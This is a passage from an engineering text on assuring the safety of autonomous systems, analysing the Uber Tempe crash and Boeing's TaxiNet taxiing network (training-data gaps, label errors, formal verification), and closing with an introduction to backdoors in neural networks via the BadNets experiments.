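| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
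| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from a typical goal for its class and the object's earlier positions. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary.

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It then treated Herzberg as a new object and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the classification lasted for another reading, the software again had a little history, but it combined this with an assumed goal for her of following the lane. It therefore predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would continue up the road beside the car. For more than four seconds, none of its predictions had her crossing into the car's path, although her recorded positions,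 taken together, would have shown her moving steadily towards it.

Uber's design also did not properly account for jaywalkers, people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians near a crosswalk, but it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians elsewhere. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

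The importance of this omission is less clear than early news coverage suggested. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, says that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The main report repeats this, but its analysis also states that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks. *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*, a commentary published on the day of the hearing, concludes that the crosswalk flaws played no role in the crash.

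The commentary is probably right in a narrow sense. Adding the missing goal for pedestrians might not have saved Herzberg by itself, because that goal can't affect an object that the software never classifies as a pedestrian. The broader and more important omission was that the design had no dependable way to anticipate that an object would cross the road when the software was unsure what the object was.

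### The rules for emergency braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of what it took to be a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. (Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes. A high jerk feels like a sudden stamp on the brakes.)

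In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator when this second began. After the second had passed, the software braked as hard as it could within its limits if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had decided that the software should not brake hard if doing so would only make a collision less severe.

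The car's stopping distance shows what these rules meant in practice. A car braking from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At 45 mph, or 20.1 m/s, and 7 m/s², this is 20.1² / 14, or about 29 metres. At its original speed, the car would cover that distance in 1.4 seconds, so full braking would have stopped it short of Herzberg if it had begun more than 1.4 seconds before impact. The software recognised the emergency about 0.2 seconds too late for the car to stop in time.

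This calculation assumes that the brakes reach 7 m/s² immediately. Under Uber's jerk limit, they would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach it, and the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop. It would therefore have had to start braking 2.1 seconds before impact, when the software still classified Herzberg as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

The car could brake harder than Uber's limits allowed. Police found that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. At that rate it could have stopped in about 22 metres, roughly the distance it had left 1.2 seconds before impact. It would probably still have hit her, because brakes take a moment to build up pressure, but it would have been going slowly. The collision was "unavoidable" at 1.2 seconds mainly because of the limits Uber had chosen.

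The one-second wait used up nearly all of the remaining distance. It also made the permission to brake afterwards almost useless. By definition, an emergency already required more braking than the limits allowed, and waiting could only increase the braking required unless the obstacle moved away or the software found another path. The permission therefore applied only if the emergency had eased during the wait, and Uber relied on the operator in all other cases.

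According to the NTSB, Uber built in the wait because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. Unnecessary sudden braking can cause rear-end collisions. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the back of the test car, though this doesn't show that sudden braking was the cause. A developer who suppresses braking because detection is unreliable still needs another safeguard that works within that second.

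The rule against braking to reduce harm is harder to defend. Braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph if the brakes had responded at once. Under Uber's jerk limit, the impact speed would still have been 30 mph or more. The rule also counted a collision as certain if the car couldn't stop in time, which is wrong when the person is moving. Macrae reports a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk another 2.1 feet to get clear of the car. That takes about half a second at a normal walking pace, and immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car by almost that long.

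### Disabling the Volvo's own brakes

The Volvo came from the factory with a system that warned of collisions and braked automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. Uber designed the test car so that this system was off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. The factory system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to pass. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

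These results may be somewhat optimistic. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the manufacturer's stated limit for avoiding or mitigating collisions with pedestrians was 43 mph, about the speed the car was travelling. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

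Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for switching the system off. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Ladkin (2019) partly defends the decision in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a system-safety mailing list. Running two safety systems at once means analysing every way they could interact, which can be an enormous task.

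That justifies switching one system off, but not leaving its job undone. Uber's software braked less hard than Volvo's and did not brake at all in some situations where Volvo's would have. Comparing the two systems' emergency functions during integration would have revealed the gap. Uber also solved both technical problems within nine months of the crash, by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority.

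### The safety driver as a safeguard

With Volvo's system off and its own software's braking limited, Uber depended on the person in the driver's seat. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked only after it.

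The NTSB concludes that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The agency estimates that full braking had to begin no later than about 2 seconds before impact. This estimate looks cautious, because it seems to be based on the 2.1 seconds a complete stop takes, and the car would have covered the same distance in less time without braking.

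The car would have given even an attentive operator little help. Its alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Uber also expected operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, so an operator who saw Herzberg would have had to judge, in time to act, whether the car was about to brake by itself.

People are bad at this kind of monitoring. NTSB cites a long line of research on automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. As a result, supervisors become worse at catching the automation's mistakes as it improves. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. It was therefore doubtful to require one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for a whole shift, ready to react within a second or two, regardless of how this operator behaved.

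Uber had weakened the safeguard about five months earlier. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes the second as a co-pilot who called out road signs and identified abnormal driving by the car. Uber removed the co-pilot after a new tablet made it easier to log events, and the change also let it run more cars. The tablet replaced the co-pilot's note-taking, but there was no longer a second person to watch the road or notice that the operator was watching television.

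Supervision was weak too. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but managers seldom looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. It seems to have treated these cases mostly as individual misconduct rather than as evidence that its main safeguard was unreliable.

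### Which stage was to blame?

The NTSB concludes that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against operator complacency as contributing factors, and attributes all three to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it lists are Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

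The website Visual Expert calls this division surprising, because the NTSB accepts the evidence that people lose vigilance when they monitor automation. The criticism is fair, since it makes little sense to separate the inattentive person from the design of the job if the job predictably causes inattention. However, the NTSB was explaining a crash, not finding where flaws entered a system. The operator's inattention that night was a fault that arose in operation, after Uber had already come to rely on her attention.

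The flaws entered at several stages:

| Flaw | Entry stage | Earliest check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| No goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Requirements | A list of road users and their likely behaviour |
| Earlier positions discarded when the classification changed | Software design, with no requirement to prevent it | Analysis of what follows from a wrong classification |
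| One-second wait, and no braking merely to reduce harm | Requirements for emergencies | The stopping-distance sum |
| Volvo's emergency braking disabled | Integration | Comparison of the two systems' emergency functions |
| Second operator removed | Operation of the test fleet | Risk assessment before the change |
| Weak supervision of the remaining operator | Operation of the test fleet | Regular review of the camera recordings |

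Hazard analysis is missing from the middle column because it is a check rather than a part of the car. Poor hazard analysis failed to catch the wrong braking rule but did not put it into the software. The last two rows are also hard to place. The car was an unfinished prototype, so Uber saw the drive as part of development, but everyone else on the road was exposed to the car as if it were in service.

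An attentive operator would probably have prevented Herzberg's death. Volvo's automatic braking probably would have too, and software that kept a record of her earlier positions quite possibly would have. Since any of several changes could have prevented the death, it makes little sense to look for a single entry stage for the crash.

The question still has a useful answer for each flaw separately. The wrong prediction of Herzberg's path goes back to requirements and early design. Her crossing and the unstable classifications activated the flaw, and investigators discovered it during the operation stage, after her death. The safeguards were weakened at later stages and need separate entries in any record. A company that recorded only the operator's inattention would replace the operator and leave the software unchanged. Recording only the missing requirement would also be a mistake, because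 a prototype will always have some missing requirements, and the safeguards exist to deal with them.

### The analysis that would have asked

The basic question at the requirements stage was who might be on the road, and where. The technique for asking it is hazard identification, in which engineers list the dangerous situations a system could meet before they settle how it should behave. Ladkin argues that a decent version of this process would have caught both the unsuitable object categories and the repeated loss of tracking history. (He was working from a press account published before the final report, and appears to have believed that the software had no way to represent a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.)

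*Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) applies a more structured method called bow-tie analysis. An analyst writes an undesirable event in the middle of a diagram, here a pedestrian in the car's path. The analyst lists the threats that could lead to the event on the left, with the barriers that should prevent it, and its consequences on the right, with the barriers that should limit them. The analyst also notes what could weaken each barrier.

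In their diagram, the threat is a pedestrian crossing a major highway. Once an engineer writes that down, the missing requirement is hard to overlook, because the next step is to ask what stops the threat. The barriers include classification, path prediction, braking and the safety driver. The driver appears on both sides of the diagram, since she could act before or after Herzberg entered the car's path. The diagram also shows false alarms and distraction, which weaken the barriers. An analyst could then see that several barriers depended on correct classification, and that the only one that did not was the lone safety driver.

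The method has gaps. Ryan Conmy and her co-authors point out that their diagram omits regulators and pressure from company directors, which other analyses of the crash identify as causes. The second operator, whom Uber had removed, is only implicit in the diagram because analysts don't usually draw barriers that don't exist, even though Uber should have justified the removal. They also built the diagram from the accident report, so they already knew which threat to include.

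A bow-tie is most useful for threats from outside. To find the loss of tracking history, engineers can ask what happens if the classifier gives the wrong answer. They can analyze any component this way, by supposing each of its outputs is wrong and following the consequences. They would have needed to assume only that a developmental classifier would sometimes be inconsistent, without imagining Herzberg or her bicycle. Engineers using STPA could have found the same problem by asking how a necessary braking command might fail to arrive.

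No technique guarantees that someone will think of the right situation. *Missing no Interaction*, a study of STPA for automated driving, observes that finding overlooked interactions in a specification is still mostly creative work, such as brainstorming. After an accident, it is easy to say that analysts would have thought of the situation that caused it.

People at Uber already knew about jaywalkers, so hindsight is a weak excuse for the missing requirement. The company trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met them on the road. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber used this knowledge to train operators but did not turn it into a software requirement. A hazard analysis that included a few operators could have identified the gap in an afternoon.

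Testing could also have caught the omission later, but Macrae notes that Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests or met formal safety requirements. The NTSB records that the company had a technical system-safety team but no formal safety plan or operational safety manager.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then, it had changed the software in several ways:

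- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk could now have the goal of crossing the road.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.
- The one-second wait was gone, and the car could brake hard merely to reduce harm.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³, so the brakes could reach 7 m/s² in about a third of a second.
- Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking stayed on while Uber's software was driving.

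Uber also put a second person back in every car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The company created a separate safety department and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing. It expected to take four or five years to introduce its full safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks.

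Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software to see whether the changes made since the crash would have helped Herzberg. According to the NTSB, this version correctly classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away. It predicted that she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to stop without an emergency.

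The replay is good evidence that Uber had fixed the flaws involved in this crash, but it doesn't show which change mattered most, because the new version included other improvements. It is much weaker evidence that Uber would find the next missing requirement before it caused an accident. Uber also reported that removing the one-second wait had not increased false alarms, but this result covered only speeds of up to 25 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph, so at the lower speed the software can wait much longer before braking. Removing the wait remained untested at 45 mph, a speed at which the original rule had to work.

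## Training data: the TaxiNet aircraft taxiing system

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network from Boeing that helps an aircraft steer itself along the centreline of a runway. Unlike Uber's test car, which had no requirement covering people who cross away from crosswalks, TaxiNet had a clear requirement to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In simulation, it failed a relaxed version of this requirement in almost half of all runs, and the evidence points to gaps in its training images.

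The aircraft has a forward-facing camera on its right wing. The network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A hand-written controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle, so the design is modular and the network is its only learned component.

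Boeing developed TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme aimed for what the US Department of Defense calls continual assurance, in which engineers provide provisional evidence of safety at design time, then keep checking and updating it while the system operates. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes an 18-month first phase in which research teams tried their assurance tools on test vehicles, including an undersea robot and a military off-road vehicle. Boeing contributed a flight simulation and a small test aircraft.

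One of the tools was VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, that generates simulated tests for systems with learned components. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes its use on TaxiNet. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without describing its training images, so they did not know where it was likely to fail. They learned the training details only after drawing their first conclusions. They then trained their own copy of TaxiNet and repeated the experiments. The published numbers come from this second round.

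Fremont and colleagues call TaxiNet a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy, but Boeing has continued with the idea. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the company demonstrated a learned taxiing system on a Cessna Caravan in a joint project with the European aviation regulator.

### Describing the conditions and searching for failures

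A tester can often make a neural network fail by changing individual pixels, but a real camera might never produce the resulting image. Fremont and colleagues varied conditions that a pilot would recognise instead. They described these in Scenic, a programming language in which a short program defines a whole range of scenes and how likely each one is. The taxiing program takes only 16 lines in the version that Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) print in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, a follow-up on monitors that warn when conditions no longer suit the network. It sets six parameters:

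- The time of day is anywhere between 6 am and 6 pm.
- Two-thirds of scenes have no rain and any of six cloud types. The rest have rain at between 25% and 100% of full strength, with one of the three cloud types that can produce it. (Cloud and rain count as two parameters.)
- The aircraft starts up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway, and pointing up to 30 degrees off course. These are the other three.

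VerifAI draws a scene from the program and sets it up in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. TaxiNet then steers the aircraft for 30 seconds. An aircraft that starts 8 metres from the line can't satisfy the 1.5-metre rule immediately, so the researchers relaxed it. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there. Fremont and colleagues write this in a logic of time as

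◇[0,10] □ (CTE ≤ 1.5)

where CTE is the size of the cross-track error in metres. The diamond means "at some moment in the first 10 seconds" and the square means "from then on, always".

The toolkit also gives each run a score, called its robustness, which is positive for a pass and negative for a failure. For the original rule, the score is 1.5 minus the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline in metres, so a greatest distance of 1.2 metres scores 0.3 and one of 4 metres scores −2.5. A search-based test generator can look for failures by seeking runs with lower scores. Engineers call this falsification, because a single failing run disproves the claim that the system always meets its requirement. Passing runs can't prove the claim, and deciding how many would be reassuring is part of acceptance testing.

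Random sampling was enough to expose failures in TaxiNet. Fremont and colleagues simulated more than 4,000 randomly chosen scenes, and the aircraft met the relaxed requirement in only 55.2% of them. It left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

### From failures to causes

To find out why, the researchers plotted the scores against each parameter. The aircraft consistently failed to follow the line in the early morning but nearly always succeeded in the late morning. It also veered off the runway if it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along it. The airport map showed that another runway crosses at about 1,450 metres, where no centreline or edge markings were visible in the simulated images.

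The effect of cloud was harder to explain. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, as one might expect in dim light, but at 2 pm it did worse under a clear sky. Brightness could not be the reason for the afternoon result, because TaxiNet performed very well at noon, the brightest time of day. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Cloud made the shadow much fainter.

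They tested this explanation by fixing the aircraft's starting position, removing the clouds and varying only the time of day. They ran the series once with shadows and once with shadows switched off in the simulator. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. The experiment is convincing because the two series differed only in the shadows, a comparison that would be impossible on a real runway.

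To find the component at fault, Fremont and colleagues next replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and repeated the failing runs. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's wrong estimates had caused the failures, and the controller steered adequately in these runs when its inputs were right. A more tolerant controller, such as one that ignored sudden jumps in the estimates, might still have prevented some of the failures.

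A network can make wrong estimates because of its training images, its structure or the way engineers trained it. To separate the effect of the images from that of the training settings, the researchers retrained TaxiNet on three selections of new images from scenes that the Scenic program had generated, keeping the settings and the number of images the same.

| Training images | Runs that met the relaxed requirement | Runs that left the runway |
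|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly over the program's ranges | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

New images alone raised the success rate by at least 27 percentage points, and the retrained network performed consistently throughout the day and under every type of cloud. The one-point gap between random and evenly spread scenes could be chance, but the fall in runway departures from 3.9% to 0.6% is too large to be chance.

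This is strong but indirect evidence that the morning and shadow failures came from the data. Fremont and colleagues don't say what the original images showed, so readers can't tell how many were taken in the early morning or on clear afternoons. The comparison also favours the new networks, because the same program generated their training images and their tests. The 82% figure therefore applies to conditions that engineers had already thought of, on one runway in one simulator.

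### Why the intersection was harder to fix

Neither of the first two retrained networks handled the intersection well. For the third, the researchers raised the share of scenes between 1,200 and 1,600 metres from 20% to 50%, and reduced the share between 400 and 1,200 metres from 40% to 10%. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the line. It also did worse than before on the rest of the runway.

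VerifAI can decide which scenes to focus on without an engineer's help, using cross-entropy sampling to repeatedly shift its probabilities towards scenes that have produced failures. After about 1,200 runs with the first retrained network, it was choosing starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 metres 79% of the time. The method is useful for systems with too many parameters to inspect on a chart.

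Adding images of the weak spot to the training data made the aircraft perform worse, however. The researchers took the first retrained network, which had met the requirement in 82% of runs, and trained it further with 20% more images. The success rate rose to 85% when the extra images were ordinary scenes, stayed at 82% when they came from the automatic search, and fell to 73% when they showed the intersection, where the network had failed.

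More training data may not fully solve the problem, because an image that shows neither the centreline nor the edge markings may contain too little information to locate the aircraft. In that case, the system might need a second sensor, a controller that holds its course across the gap, or an operational domain that excludes intersections. Fremont and colleagues suggest larger training sets and a more complex network. They acknowledge that even their best network, which failed in 14% of runs, is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

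### Relevant, complete, balanced and accurate data

Ashmore and colleagues set out four properties that a dataset should have if engineers are to rely on it.

| Property | Meaning | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The data match the behaviour wanted in the operational domain | German road signs for a car that will drive in Britain |
| Complete | The samples cover the possible inputs, including combinations of features | Animal photographs in which each species always has the same background |
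| Balanced | No class or feature is badly under-represented within the dataset | Almost everyone in a dataset for all ages is between 20 and 40 |
| Accurate | Measurements and labels are correct | A pedestrian labelled as a cyclist |

Completeness depends on which inputs the data ought to cover, and Ashmore and colleagues distinguish four sets of inputs. The input domain contains everything the model can accept, including images of pure noise. Within it, the operational domain contains the inputs the model may receive in its intended use, the failure domain those it may receive when another part of the system has failed, and the adversarial domain those it may receive during an attack. An image showing a fly on the camera lens belongs to the operational domain because the fly comes from the environment, whereas an image taken through a cracked lens belongs to the failure domain because part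 of the system has broken.

This distinction affects how engineers plan data collection. They may get images with flies by operating the camera outdoors for long enough. To cover the failure domain, they need to go through the design and list the faults that could affect the image. They then usually imitate those faults, since breaking real cameras is expensive and sometimes dangerous.

TaxiNet's morning and shadow failures belong to the operational domain, since nothing on the aircraft had broken and nobody had attacked it. Fremont and colleagues describe their scenes as the network's normal operating conditions, so the flaw was that the training data did not fully cover conditions within the domain. The flaw entered in data management, most likely during collection. Low light or a shadow activated it, and the researchers discovered it by simulation during development.

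In principle, someone could have checked the images against a written list of operating conditions before training. Charts of one feature at a time, which Ashmore and colleagues find surprisingly informative, would have revealed a missing hour of the day. They could easily have missed the shadow problem, because a dataset may contain many afternoon images and many clear-sky images but very few from clear afternoons. Checking combinations takes more work, since twelve hours, six cloud types and twenty 100-metre stretches of runway already give 1,440 of them, before counting rain, angle or distance from the line.

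Such a check also covers only the features someone has listed. The shadow was not among the six parameters in the Scenic program, and it was found only because time and cloud together determined how visible it was. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) describes a separately trained TaxiNet whose developers used 40,000 simulated images from one runway and one type of aircraft. They varied the weather and the aircraft's position and angle, and artificially changed the brightness, contrast and blur. Adjusting existing images in this way wouldn't necessarily have helped, because darkening an image to imitate a gloomy morning can't add a shadow that moves across the runway.

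Testing on images held out from the same collection might also have missed the gap, because those images would have lacked the same conditions.

The third retrained network illustrates the problem of balance. Because the researchers kept the number of images fixed, every extra picture of the intersection replaced a picture of somewhere else. Label accuracy was TaxiNet's smallest problem, since a simulator can supply the aircraft's exact position for each image. People label most driving datasets by drawing boxes around objects and naming them, and they make mistakes.

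### Wrong labels in driving datasets

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels in KITTI, one of the most widely used driving datasets, were missing or inaccurate. Several annotators searched each image for people whom the others had not yet marked. For every box, at least 11 people then answered whether it contained a real human, and another 11 answered what the person was doing. These questions took about 125 seconds of people's time per box, on top of the time needed to draw it, which helps explain why dataset makers seldom work this way.

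In a larger study, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt and colleagues relabelled all the main object classes in KITTI and did similar work on three other datasets. Experts who reviewed a sample of 600 KITTI images found that the original labels omitted 41.5% of visible objects. That figure exaggerates the problem because it includes objects in areas that KITTI's makers had marked "don't care". The group also made a stricter count of objects at least 40 pixels high on which the annotators largely agreed.

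| Dataset | Missing | Badly placed box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The percentages are relative to the number of original labels. The stricter count is the better guide for a safety argument about nearby road users, but it is less suitable for a fast car, which needs to detect people while they are far away and small in the image.

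Professional labelling does not eliminate errors. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) describes mistakes, some serious enough to cause safety violations, in two driving datasets labelled by leading commercial vendors. Its search tool found up to 75% of the errors it targeted. On KITTI's pedestrians, even the best method that Penquitt and colleagues tried missed up to 66% of the label errors. Automatic searches can therefore help correct some labels with little effort, but they can't show that a dataset is free of errors.

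In some cases, the right label isn't obvious. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Someone pushing a bicycle, as Elaine Herzberg was in Tempe, raises much the same question. If the labelling instructions don't settle it, different annotators will give the network contradictory examples. The flaw is then in the instructions, and correcting individual labels would not stop the contradictions from recurring.

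How much label errors matter depends on what the data are for. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten common test sets, but reports that correcting them left the ranking of models unchanged. Penquitt and colleagues also found that rankings were largely stable on their corrected datasets, although the scores changed. A developer can therefore tolerate some bad labels when choosing between two detectors. But a test set that omits 2 or 3% of pedestrians is too inaccurate to show that a detector finds 99% of them. The omitted pedestrians are also likely to be hard to detect, and the test may even penalise a detector for finding them.

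All these errors are accidental. A supplier who corrupts data on purpose can choose changes that such checks are unlikely to find.

### What a proof can establish

Formal verification can sometimes prove, within stated limits, that no failures remain, which falsification can't do. Such proofs interest aviation regulators. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), initial guidance from the European and US authorities calls for evidence that a model behaves stably across its whole operational domain, including edge cases. The same study reports that Reluplex, an early program for verifying neural networks, proved ten properties of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The computation required grew exponentially with the size of the network.

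Camera-based systems present a further difficulty, because no equation gives the image that a camera will take from a given position. Researchers therefore train a second network to generate the images, and verify the system with this generator in place of the camera. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, describe the approach for a small version of TaxiNet, which reads greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels, and for a car that has to brake for an obstacle. A proof for the aircraft goes roughly as follows:

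1. Take a small range of starting positions and headings.
2. Calculate limits on every image the generator could produce from that range.
3. Calculate limits on the network's estimates for those images, and on the steering angles that follow.
4. Use the equations of motion to find every position and heading the aircraft could reach next. For example, its distance from the centreline changes by *v* × *δ* × sin *θ*, where *v* is its speed (5 metres per second), *δ* the length of a step (0.05 seconds) and *θ* its heading error.
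5. Repeat for 16 seconds of taxiing, and check that the aircraft never reaches the edge of the runway.

The calculated limits are deliberately wide, including every state the aircraft could reach and some it couldn't. If they stay on the runway, the aircraft is safe from every starting point in the range. If they extend past the edge, the aircraft may still be safe, so the program has to divide the range of starting points and repeat the calculation.

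Other researchers had already verified the taxiing example, so Akinwande and colleagues used it only to test a better image generator. They proved new results for the braking car, dividing its starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failing run in each of the other 3,464. The best earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The work took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which is manageable for one small system but discouraging for a full-sized one.

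These guarantees apply to the system with the generator, and Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the real camera. They trained and checked their generators on simulated images. If a generator had never learned to draw the aircraft's shadow, a proof for TaxiNet would not cover any image containing that shadow. Engineers would have moved the gap from TaxiNet's training data to the generator's, where they might be less likely to look for it.

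The new generators make such gaps easier to notice. Older ones varied their images using random numbers with no physical meaning, so nobody could tell which conditions a proof covered. Akinwande and colleagues tie the variation to physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. An engineer who thinks to check for shadows can see that they are missing from the list.

A proof also covers only the property chosen for it. In the taxiing example, the aircraft fails if it leaves the runway, which means going more than 10 metres from the centreline. Boeing originally required it to stay within 1.5 metres, so a proof of the 10-metre property doesn't show that the aircraft meets Boeing's requirement. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) also includes a taxiing network joined to an image generator. The task is to show that the network's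 output stays close to that of a simpler mathematical model, which may help with a later safety proof but doesn't itself prove safety.

Developers may also have to choose between an accurate network and one that is easy to verify, and a developer who cares only about completing the proof would choose the less accurate one. Akinwande and colleagues compared networks that estimate the distance to the obstacle from colour images of the braking scene. The most accurate network was wrong by 0.17 metres on average, and 10 cells could be verified in about 10 hours of computing. A simpler network was wrong by 0.38 metres on average, but 120 cells could be verified in the same time.

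In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for an image generator, but their method gives a probability rather than a guarantee. They run TaxiNet on a set of images and count how often it gives each estimate for each true position and heading. They convert these counts to probabilities, which a program combines with the controller and the equations of motion to calculate the chance that the aircraft strays too far. The method works for a network of any size because the program never examines the network's internal structure.

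Watson and colleagues divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones, which fits the early-morning failures in the simulator. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), an earlier study that did not separate them, reports 69.99% for all 11,108 images. For an aircraft that usually starts on the line and pointing along it, the calculated risk of straying too far over 40 time steps was at most 3.0% in bright conditions and 55.1% in dark ones. With the images pooled, it was 30.7%, which overstates the risk about tenfold in bright conditions and greatly understates it in dark ones.

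Small risks also add up over a long journey. Watson and colleagues prove that if the risk in every stretch is at most *ε*, and each stretch leaves the aircraft in a suitable state to begin the next, the risk over *k* stretches is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*. With a risk of at most 1% per stretch, the upper bound over 50 stretches is about 39%.

The accuracy of these probabilities depends on the images used to estimate them, and an expert has to decide in advance which conditions to separate. Someone who thought of light and dark but not of shadows would put noon and mid-afternoon in the same group. The calculation also treats the network's mistakes at successive steps as independent once the aircraft's true position and heading are known. A shadow stays in view from one image to the next, so the network could make the same mistake many times in a row and steer the aircraft steadily off the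 line. The calculation could greatly underestimate how often such runs of mistakes occur.

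## Data and models from outside: hidden backdoors

A malicious supplier of data or trained models can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model fail when the attacker's trigger is present. Nobody chose the conditions in which TaxiNet failed, but an attacker chooses the trigger and can pick one that the buyer is very unlikely to test.

### The BadNets experiments

An early demonstration came from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, who considered two ways in which a developer may depend on outsiders:

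- The developer lacks computing power and sends a dataset and a network design to a training service. The service returns a trained network, and the developer accepts it if it is accurate enough on images the service hasn't seen.
- The developer downloads a trained network from a public repository and retrains part of it for a related task.

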